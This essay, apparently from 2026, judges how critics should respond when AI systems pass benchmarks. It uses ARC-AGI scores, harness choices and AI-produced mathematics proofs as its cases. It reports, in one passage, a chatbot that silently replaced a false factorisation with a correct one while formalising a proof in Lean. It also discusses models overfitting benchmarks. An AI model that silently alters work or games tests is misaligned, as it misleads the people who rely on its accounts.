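*Summits and Goalposts*, a 2026 essay, applies a distinction from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. When observations contradict a theory, its defenders usually change something to save it. In a progressive research programme the change leads to new predictions, while in a degenerating one it only explains away the contradictory observations. For example, when astronomers found that Uranus did not move as Newton's laws predicted, they proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet should be. Johann Galle looked there with his telescope and found Neptune. By contrast, astronomers who believed that the Earth was at the centre of the universe kept adding epicycles, small extra circles in the planets' paths. According to the essay, these fitted the known motions but predicted nothing new.

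By this standard, when a system passes a critic's test, the critic should say what is still missing and propose a new test that could show when a system has it. Only giving reasons why the latest success doesn't count is an ad hoc defense of the critic's original position.

The essay also shows how someone can sincerely discover a new criterion. In a discussion of whether people can be friends with chatbots, a student with close online friends realised that they all assumed they would meet if one of them travelled nearby, and that a friend who didn't get in touch would cause hurt. The student had never needed to state this assumption, because human friends can always meet in principle. One way to check such a criterion is to ask whether it matters in cases that involve no machine. This one does, because people who had never heard of chatbots could still be hurt in this way.

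However, the comparison with Neptune is too generous to benchmark designers. Galle might have found no planet where Urbain Le Verrier had calculated Neptune would be. Le Verrier later proposed another unseen planet to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, and nobody ever found it. A designer who chooses tasks that current models fail takes no such risk in predicting that those models will score badly. It is riskier to predict that models that fail the test will also struggle with other work that needs the same ability, and that models that pass will do that work better. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) claims that earlier tests in Chollet's series "predicted and tracked major AI breakthroughs", from reasoning models to coding agents. But scores on many other benchmarks also rose during those years, so this is weak evidence that his tests measured the ability that mattered.

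### How far a pass should move a critic

Bayes' rule shows how much a pass should count. The numbers here are illustrative. Imagine 1,000 AI systems, of which 100 have some wide ability, such as being able to learn unfamiliar tasks quickly. The prior probability that any one of them has it is then 0.10. Suppose that a system with the ability passes a test 95% of the time and a system without it passes 5% of the time. Then 95 systems with the ability pass, and so do 45 without it. The probability that a system that passed has the ability is

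95 / (95 + 45) ≈ 0.68

Now suppose people learn that systems without the ability pass half the time, perhaps because there is a shortcut. Then 450 of them pass, and the probability is

95 / (95 + 450) ≈ 0.17

So a critic can reasonably withdraw most of the credit they gave for a pass. But 0.17 is still higher than 0.10, so a critic who returns to 0.10 has ignored the result.

The critic also needs a reason to replace 5% with 50%, and the pass itself provides part of one. Suppose people initially think the test is equally likely to be good (5%) or poor (50%). After a pass, the probability that the test is poor rises from 0.50 to about 0.80, and the probability that the system has the ability rises from 0.10 to about 0.28. Togelius is therefore right that we learn about the task from a success, but we also learn about the machine. To bring the probability that the system has the ability down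 to 0.17, the critic needs separate evidence that the test is poor, such as an obviously narrow system that also passes it.

Failures have to count as evidence too. With the original numbers, a failure lowers the probability from 0.10 to less than 0.01. A critic who would have cited that failure against the system has to accept a pass as evidence for it, because a test that gives no information when the system passes gives none when it fails.

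Weak evidence adds up. About 77 of the 100 systems with the ability would pass five independent tests of the poor kind, and so would about 28 of the 900 without it. A system that passes all five therefore has a 0.73 probability of having the ability. A critic who would not change their mind after any number of passes is not updating. Either they started by giving the ability a probability of zero, which no evidence can change, or they believe that systems without the ability are just as likely to pass, in which case the tests were pointless.

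The calculation assumes that a system without the ability is no more likely to pass one test because it passed another. This is often false, because similar tests may allow the same shortcut or resemble the same training data. If a system without the ability has an 80% chance of passing each later test once it has passed the first, five passes raise the probability that a system has the ability to only 0.30. If the five tests are so alike that every system passes all of them or none, the probability stays at 0.17, the same as after one pass. A critic can therefore fairly ask for a different kind of task instead of more successes at the same kind.

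### The three versions of ARC-AGI

Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, with his 2019 paper. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but requires more steps and combinations of rules. In ARC-AGI-3, the solver plays a turn-based game with no instructions or stated goal, and has to explore to find out how the game works and what counts as winning.

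The table's early ARC-AGI-1 scores come from a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) reprints, and its first ARC-AGI-2 scores come from eWeek. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the July 2026 scores. Chollet and Mike Knoop started ARC Prize, the non-profit foundation that now runs the tests.

| Test | Launch | Scores near launch | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024); 87.5% (o3, December 2024); 97.5% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
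| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 0% to 1.3% (several models) | 90.4% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% or less | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026); 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the test software (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

According to *Summits and Goalposts*, the first test lasted about five years before a model did well on it, the second about a year, and the third just over five months.

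The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) says in *ARC-AGI-3* that people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a task from the first version of ARC-AGI and about 300 seconds for one from the second. More than 400 people tried tasks from the second version, and 486 tried candidate games for the third. ARC Prize announced the third version with the line "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize could include it if at least two of them finished it, so the 100% doesn't mean that a typical person solves every game. Similarly, in a talk summarised by AI Engineer, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, said that people had solved every task in the second version, which doesn't mean that each person solved them all.

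AI systems also get a stricter kind of score. On each level a system receives

score = (h / a)²

where a is the number of moves it makes and h is the number made by a human player chosen as the baseline, with a cap on credit for beating that player. A system that needs twice as many moves gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Someone who finished every game slowly would also score far below 100%. The announcement's two numbers therefore exaggerate the gap, although it was certainly large in March.

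ARC Prize soon made the test easier. At launch, the baseline was the second-best of the ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. By late April, the baseline was a player near the middle of those who had completed the level. If the second-best player took 10 moves and the middle one took 14, a system that took 14 would have scored 51% under the old rule and 100% under the new one. ARC Prize changed the rule while the best models still scored below 1%, so the change can't have been a reaction to a success. However, later scores may be higher than they would have been under the old rule.

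### Whether the newer versions were fair demands

Chollet changed his mind when o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, scored 87.5% on his first test. He wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3". The test's successor, ARC-AGI-2, followed three months later. ARC Prize (2025) credited o3 with the first real step in fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, but objected that such systems were very inefficient and needed a lot of human supervision during training to adapt to new fields. This meets the essay's standard, since ARC Prize still credited the old result, named what it thought was missing and supplied a test.

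ARC Prize announced the demands of the third version well before models had met those of the second. It ran a competition with a preview of the games in July and August 2025. In January 2026, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) listed the new abilities that the full test would require, including exploration, planning, memory and working out a goal. The winning entry in the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2 had scored only 24%, though its computing power was limited.

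ARC Prize later gave less credit for high scores on the first two versions of ARC-AGI because it believes that developers' models have overfitted them, learning features of these tests that don't carry over to new problems. A developer could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. ARC Prize's evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 referred to the numbers in a puzzle by the colours they stand for in ARC-AGI, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the colours. This strongly suggests that the model had seen ARC data in training, but it doesn't show how much of the score depended on that.

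Better evidence of a shortcut came in September 2026. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, trained from scratch on ARC data alone. It solved about 76% of the first version's public evaluation tasks. Training it and generating the answers took just over four hours on one graphics processor. The company reported this result itself, and it doesn't cover the private tasks used for official scores. But a model trained only on coloured grids clearly lacks wide ability, so its score is a good reason to raise the estimate of how often a narrow system passes. The same model solved only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2 tasks, which suggests that the second version was a better test as well as a harder one.

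ARC Prize tried to make practice on the public games less helpful in the third version of its benchmark. It published 25 games as a demonstration and kept private 110 others with different, harder mechanics.

### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

A harness is the software that manages a model's memory, tools and attempts during a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model has to write notes on anything it will need later. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features for preserving the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compressing long conversations. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

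At launch, ARC Prize excluded special harnesses from its official scores because people can build their own solutions into them. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on one game from 0% to 97.1% but left it at 0% on another. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official setup made GPT-5.6 Sol look weaker than it was. The two settings keep the model's reasoning and compress the conversation. With them on, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. The settings contain no strategies for particular games, so ARC Prize's objection to the Duke harness doesn't apply to them.

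The Standard score is the right one for comparing models from different companies. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol had used the Standard harness. With that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still about eight times Sol's score, so TNW's headline overstates the harness's role.

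The Provider Adapter score seems fairer for comparing Astra with people. The human players could remember what they had been thinking a few moves earlier, though they had no notepad. Memory evidently matters a great deal in these games, since with the reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 35.2% with the Standard harness and 96.7% with the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. This requirement is doubtful because a person who forgot every thought they hadn't written down would probably play badly too.

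The choice among Astra's settings matters much less than the choice of harness, which made a difference of 37 points. Live Science reports that OpenAI's draft announcement gave an ARC-AGI-3 score of 98.6%, and the published version gave 99.9%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, criticised OpenAI's changes to several figures as "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions to find the highest score. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores match ARC Prize's results for different levels of reasoning effort, and choosing the higher one gained OpenAI 1.3 points.

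Before launch, ARC Prize, which built the test, expected that a machine might need many more moves than a person even when it solved a game. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize itself reported that its prediction had failed and called the result a "material milestone".

The official score measures efficiency only by the number of moves. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, while human players were paid roughly $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Whether Astra is as efficient as a person on these games depends on whether one counts moves or dollars.

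### OpenAI's AGI claim and ARC Prize's refusal

At the launch on 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that in a couple of years people might date the creation of AGI to about this time, and added, "I think it might be about this model." Kamradt, quoted in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, said that the model had effectively reached "human parity on the benchmark". But ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI, and Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

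ARC Prize had already stated this limit on what its tests could show. *ARC-AGI-2 overview with François Chollet* (2025), a forum post about one of his talks, says a high score does not show that a system is AGI. In the same year, The Decoder quoted ARC Prize on the gap between how easily people and machines learn: "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI." Closing the gap on one test is therefore necessary for AGI but not sufficient. A person can consistently say this both before and after a machine passes the test.

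ARC Prize's description of the test changed after Astra's result. In the spring, when models were failing, its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* said the games made "the same demands real-world tasks make of agents". In September, ARC Prize stressed that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world. Both statements can be true, because a simple game can require planning and exploration without being much like office work. But readers also needed the second statement in the spring, when low scores could be taken as evidence that AI couldn't handle real work.

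News reports made the test sound more decisive than ARC Prize's caveats justified. In April, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* called the test a possible "canary in the coalmine". In the same report, Chollet said only that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI. ARC Prize acknowledged such progress in September.

Other measurements give reason for caution about Brockman's claim. At launch, Astra scored 61, the same as Sol, on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. It made fewer false statements on a test of knowledge but did worse on some workplace tasks, customer support and scientific programming. An average can hide real improvements, and Astra got a record mathematics score on Epoch's index. But a model that had become much better at learning unfamiliar tasks would probably have improved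 more widely.

It is also unclear how Astra became so good at the games. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI trained it on, so they can't rule out that it practiced on many similar games, a danger ARC Prize had named at launch. A complete agent system can also raise a weaker model's score. NVIDIA reported in August that its own system had raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30% to 100%.

A system without wide ability is less likely to pass ARC-AGI-3 than the first version of ARC-AGI, because ARC-AGI-3 has private games and a human baseline. Astra's result should therefore substantially raise the estimated probability that it can learn unfamiliar tasks, though not to near certainty. The estimate should rise less for work that is unlike a short game with fixed rules.

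### The demand that comes next

ARC Prize had apparently not launched a successor to ARC-AGI-3 by early December 2026. In September it said it was exploring how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors. According to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), a summary of an interview with Knoop, the foundation had planned yearly releases up to a fifth version. Case and Danger's paper *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) already refers to ARC-AGI-4 as a test of open-ended innovation.

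By November 2025, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI* web page already said that only humans were capable of open-ended innovation and discovery, so ARC Prize didn't invent this demand in response to Astra. But the demand so far only names a topic. Until it comes with tasks, human results and a pass mark, nobody can say whether a system has met it, and it would be unfair to say that a system has failed.

The new topic may also fit less well with the principle behind the series. The first three versions tested things that ordinary people could do without special training. If the fourth requires original discoveries, many of the people who solved the games might fail it. It would still measure something worth knowing, but a machine's failure would no longer show that it lacks an ability most people have.

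ARC Prize calls the gap it measures "definitionally a moving target", which could become an excuse for never accepting any result. Its principle implies that the target stops moving when designers can no longer find tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. But that depends partly on how inventive the designers are, and a determined designer may always find some odd puzzle that machines fail. A new version of the benchmark is more convincing if it tests an ability that also matters elsewhere.

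### Tests for a fair demand

A demand for a harder demonstration is fair to the extent that it meets these conditions:

- It addresses the claim in dispute. A claim about one job calls for evidence of reliable work at that job, while a claim about general intelligence calls for unfamiliar tasks of different kinds.
- The critic states the task, the pass mark and the permitted tools and memory before the next system tries it.
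- The people with whom the claim compares the machine can do the task under similar conditions.
- If the critic discounts an earlier pass, there is evidence besides the pass itself that a system without the ability could have managed it.
- The critic says beforehand what a pass would change, and does change that view, at least a little, when a system passes.

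## What was claimed and demanded of AI in mathematics

Mathematics is a good field for comparing the two reactions because people who distrust a company can often check its result themselves. Between July 2025 and November 2026, AI systems went from school competition problems to the Riemann hypothesis. Critics made several different demands during that time, some of them much older than the results.

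### From the Olympiad to the Erdős problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual competition for school students, who get six problems over two days and must write a full proof for each. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six, scoring 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. The problems were new, but the organisers already had solutions and knew that a gifted teenager could solve each problem within hours.

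Junehyuk Jung, a mathematician at Brown University and visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, told Reuters that mathematicians were less than a year away from using AI to solve open research problems. Terence Tao of UCLA, a Fields Medalist, then raised the issue of test conditions, pointing out that students would also do much better if they had days instead of hours, or could submit only the best of many attempts. He declined to comment on self-reported results unless the company had disclosed its method before the competition. He made this demand only after the results were out, but it is a normal requirement for an experiment, and a company could meet it the following year.

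Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left hundreds of open problems, and Thomas Bloom keeps a public list of them. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them and made progress on eleven others. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his list, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a paper with a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers with solutions. Weil deleted the post. Finding forgotten papers is useful, but Weil had claimed new solutions. Bloom was correcting a mistake about novelty, as Dreyfus did when he traced the isosceles proof to Pappus, rather than asking for a harder task.

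Three months later, Elon Musk made the broadest claim, saying on a podcast in January that "math is going to be extremely trivial for AI", according to AFP's report in The Straits Times, *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* (2026). The quoted forecast includes no date or test, so no event in 2026 could have refuted it.

### The unit-distance conjecture

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a flat surface. A square grid with unit spacing has about 2n such pairs, because nearly every point has one neighbour to the right and one above. A better choice of spacing gives slightly more than any fixed multiple of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for every ε > 0, the largest possible count is below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

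On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unnamed internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which says that among n points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart is at most n^(1+o(1)). According to the announcement, there is a fixed ε > 0 for which arbitrarily large sets of n points have at least n^(1+ε) such pairs. The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers, whose commentary OpenAI had requested, wrote that "no previous AI-generated proof has come close" to the standard of this one. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who had checked the proof for OpenAI, called it the only interesting result that AI had so far produced autonomously. Some people online concluded that human mathematics was over.

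Erik Hoel quotes these reactions in The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?*, an essay he subtitled "100% pure human copium". He accepts that the model produced new mathematical knowledge, which had been his own highest bar for AI, but he objects to the conclusion that models are improving so fast that they will soon automate mathematics. He argues that to show the new model was an improvement, OpenAI needed a control, meaning evidence that earlier models could not do the same thing. Without one, the result could also be explained by OpenAI trying a great many Erdős problems until the model solved one, by this problem being unusually easy for a machine, or by the researchers getting better at prompting.

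Some evidence for Hoel's point soon followed. The mathematician Xiao Ma reproduced the disproof using ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which anyone could pay to use. According to Hoel, who read the transcript, Ma gave the model few hints. He told it that a disproof was already known, asked for a few profound ideas, and then asked it to develop one of them. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that the new model makes such discoveries easier. Hoel compared this to Dumbo, the cartoon elephant who believes he needs a magic feather to fly, and said an enormous investment had produced a model that could do without the feather.

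Ma's hints helped more than Hoel allows. Most people had expected the conjecture to be true, and a model told that it is false doesn't spend time trying to prove it. Ma also chose which idea to pursue, and an expert may choose well. Still, Hoel is right that a company could automate both steps, at a higher cost, by trying to prove and disprove every open problem and following up every idea.

Ma's experiment weakens the evidence that AI had just made a leap, but it strengthens the evidence that AI could already do research, because the ability was available to any subscriber. Hoel asked why, in that case, many more problems weren't being solved. He asked for controls only after a model had met his previous standard, but his new demand was about the rate of progress, which the old standard had never measured.

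### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. If u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (internal friction) and f an outside force, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f,  ∇·u = 0

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million to anyone who settled whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth always stays smooth. The alternative is a blowup, in which the speed at some point becomes infinite after a finite time. Even then, the fluid's energy can stay finite if the fast region shrinks quickly enough. For example, if the region's radius halves while its speed doubles, its volume falls to an eighth and the square of its speed quadruples, so its energy halves.

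Clay's official statement of the Navier–Stokes problem lists four versions, and solving any one of them wins the prize. Versions A and B require a proof that flows stay smooth, while C and D require an example of a breakdown and allow a smooth outside force f to act on the fluid. One can look for such an example by choosing a flow that blows up and solving the equation for f. This is difficult because several terms become infinite at the blowup, and they have to cancel so exactly that f remains smooth.

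On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had found such a flow, a vortex that gets thinner and faster, which establishes versions C and D. Even this success was not what most people would call trivial. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model found the flow 88 hours after the effort began. If all of them had run throughout, that would be a hundred years of agent time. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports an estimated price of $6 million to $10 million for the computation.

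OpenAI said that "we are now in the next period of AI progress", which is less specific than a claim that mathematics would soon be automated. It disclosed more than it had in May, saying that it had tried all the open Millennium problems and a few others, so outsiders could see that this was the best result of several attempts. But it did not report a control of the kind Hoel had asked for, such as running the same number of agents on GPT-6 Astra, so the advance may owe as much to the number of agents as to the new model.

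Within hours, Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, objected that OpenAI had described its result on a press call without publishing anything that others could check. The demand for a checkable proof was fair, and the next day The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reported that a paper and a computer-checkable version were public. Others complained about the method. *Wired*'s Sophia Chen, quoted in The Week's *Proof*, wrote that OpenAI had used "brute force", which critics had also said of Deep Blue. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI's agents used an enormous amount of computing but had to find an argument, not just search through positions.

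The argument over OpenAI's conduct soon took up much of the discussion. Jacob Tsimerman sat on the panel described in Live Science's *'Predatory behavior': Elite mathematicians clash over OpenAI's 'solution' to million-dollar math problem*. He complained that the argument was obscuring the main news, which was that a machine had settled a question mathematicians had failed to answer for about 90 years, whoever deserved the credit.

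### Hundreds of manuscripts and the Riemann hypothesis

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by the same unreleased model. Reports differ on how many results they contain. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* gives 706 significant results, while *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a *Quanta* article that gives 377, most of them from a single prompt. If most of the results hold up, either count is enough to answer Hoel's question about why more problems weren't being solved.

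The main demands were now for openness and readable proofs. On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results, including a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Proving this is half of another Millennium problem. OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof private. Mathematicians who met at the Royal Society on 29 October complained of such secrecy and of a flood of almost unreadable papers, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

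On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. This would mean that the prime numbers stray as little as possible from their predicted frequency. Alpöge published 17 million lines of computer code but no conventional paper.

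Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that people had named this result in advance as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. But *Understanding AI* considers the possibility that the ability to solve such problems extends little beyond mathematics and code, and that the same models might struggle to plan a wedding.

### Whether the proofs are correct

Mathematicians demanded correct proofs long before AI. The Clay Mathematics Institute also had strict rules for its Millennium Prize Problems before any AI attempted them. A solution must have been published for two years and be generally accepted by mathematicians.

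AI companies now support many of their claims with Lean, a programming language in which a proof has to spell out every logical step. A small program called the kernel then checks the steps. People still have to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one they care about. On 12 November, eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions for any AI-generated Lean proof:

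- Does the formal statement match the informal one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the theorem as stated?
- Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

The groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library met all four demands for the Riemann hypothesis within a day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they ran several independently written checkers, so that a bug in one was unlikely to matter.

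A correct Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave ChatGPT a false proof of this that factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, although p(0) = 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the chatbot replaced the factorisation with the right one, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without saying so, and produced a valid proof. Someone who knew only that the code compiled might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

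Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes. One lemma in the paper controls m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5. Another estimate differs in both its statement and its proof. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. Anders Hansen believes that the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So the theorem is probably true, but people still have to check the paper by hand, and it is the only version they can try to read. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That argument concerns the worst case and doesn't show how often translations of actual papers go wrong.

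The table shows what others had confirmed by early December 2026. The details on Yang–Mills come from Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, and those on the unforced version of Navier–Stokes from Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

| Result | Confirmed | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (OpenAI, September) | The Lean code compiles | A full check of the written proof; Clay's review, which it calls "deliberately unhurried" |
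| The October manuscripts (OpenAI) | Varies by result | Buzzard's last two checks, which nobody had run on many of them by mid-November |
| Yang–Mills existence (OpenAI, October) | Five physicists chosen by OpenAI matched the Lean statement to the problem | Publication of the written proof |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude, November) | The Lean groups certified the statement and the proof | A readable account |
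| Navier–Stokes without an outside force (Buckmaster and Alpöge, November) | Nothing outside the team | A data file needed for a key step |

Proofs written without AI also need such scrutiny. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford released a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. According to Torres, several people had used AI models to find problems in it within about eight hours.

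### How much the systems owed to people

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked with Alpöge on related fluid equations for about a year, in a private collaboration that used several companies' models. The two published their results hours before OpenAI's announcement in September. OpenAI acknowledges that it started its own effort after hearing a rumour, which it later traced to them.

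Buckmaster told NPR there was "so much circumstantial evidence" that OpenAI, or possibly its agents, knew more about his and Alpöge's approach than the company admitted. The pair had kept drafts in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It added that its agents had worked on all four versions of the problem. It also said the agents' result for the simpler Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, needed no outside force, while the pair's did. At first OpenAI said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. It later said an internal investigation had shown that Buckmaster's prompts "could not have influenced the system in any way". Outsiders can't check this because OpenAI holds the records.

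Even if OpenAI is right on every point, its agents did not work independently of people. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that both teams relied heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had built blowups from an infinite sequence of smooth layers. The combined force was too rough to meet Clay's conditions, so the remaining step was to make it smooth. OpenAI's staff also steered the work by moving agents from other problems to this one, giving them the Euler solution, and using Codex to pass the best ideas between groups.

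Critics were right to mention that the result relied on earlier papers, but by the usual standards of mathematics this doesn't make it less of an achievement. Buckmaster and Alpöge built on the same papers, and nobody thinks this disqualifies them. Mathematicians have always been free to build on earlier work as long as they credit it. The demand that a result be independent of earlier human work became prominent only after AI had succeeded.

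By contrast, people had asked beforehand whether AI could work without human direction. In March, Klowden and Tao (2026) wrote in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* that deep conjectures were still out of reach of "a completely autonomous AI". The October results that came from a single prompt are better evidence of autonomy than the solution to Navier–Stokes, even if the problems were less famous. The Riemann proof is weaker evidence, since Alpöge had guided Claude for months, although he said Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

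How much a system relies on people matters most for predicting what it will do next. If AI can finish only what people have begun, it may run out of half-finished research programmes. The Yang–Mills proof built on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, thinks the problem's other half, the mass gap, has no comparable starting point, and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". The mass gap is a useful harder task because Witten named it while it was still unsolved and said why he expects it to be different.

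### Importance and new mathematics

In 1965 Dreyfus was still waiting for the important new theorem that the founders of AI had promised. In 2000 the Fields medallist Alain Connes set a more specific standard when he called the Millennium problems "totally inaccessible to computers". The unit-distance disproof arguably met the decades-old demand for an important result, and the Navier–Stokes result clearly did. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote Clay's official statement of the Navier–Stokes problem, said he was thrilled.

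After the announcement that the Navier–Stokes Millennium problem had been solved, Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford told AFP that "we are still not seeing the kind of leaps of creativity" that create new mathematics. Tao had made a similar distinction in March, which makes Abouzaid's remark sound less like an evasion. Tao said that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are fairly sure that proving it requires a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields.

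The hypothesis was a proxy task for such creativity, and now there is a proof, but nobody yet knows whether it contains the new ideas that Tao expected. On a first look, he found that it draws on large parts of existing number theory and geometry. If it turns out to be only a huge combination of known methods, the hypothesis was a poor proxy, whereas a new theory would meet Abouzaid's demand. Abouzaid should say now what would count as new mathematics, because almost any proof can look like a combination of known methods once people understand it.

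### What people learn from an unreadable proof

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a statement called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". They conceded in the first sentence that AI could solve major problems, according to the full text printed in Romanian in Digi24's *Cei mai mari 25 de matematicieni ai lumii avertizează asupra amenințării AI*. But they objected that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026). In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign that somebody had found new ideas, which others could then spend years studying. A company that treats such problems as benchmarks can get the solution without giving anyone the ideas.

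James Maynard of Oxford, who signed the statement, told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from OpenAI's proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said that the 166-page paper "is not written for humans" and doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. He thought it could help the field after serious rewriting. Buckmaster made a similar complaint about his and Alpöge's AI-assisted papers. He called one of them "AI slop" and blamed the rush to publish.

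This demand is old. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976 with a computer that checked well over a thousand cases, many mathematicians were dissatisfied, even those who believed the result. William Thurston argued in 1994 that they wanted a proof people could understand. Klowden and Tao cited him six months before the Navier–Stokes announcement, and warned that AI might prove theorems without the reasoning people need to understand them. So the medallists did not invent this demand to avoid admitting defeat. But most people judging AI had asked only whether it could solve the problems, and they made understanding their main demand after it had.

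Some mathematicians disagreed with the medallists. More than 7,000 people had signed the statement within a week, but Gowers published his reasons for not signing. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that the objections "will not age well". He pointed out that the human-written proof classifying the finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He argued that an AI's proof may also take many people to interpret, and that this isn't necessarily a flaw. Mathematicians do already tolerate proofs that no individual understands, but the people who classified the groups understood their own parts and could answer questions about them, while the physicists who checked the Yang–Mills proof said "we do not claim to fully understand"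 it.

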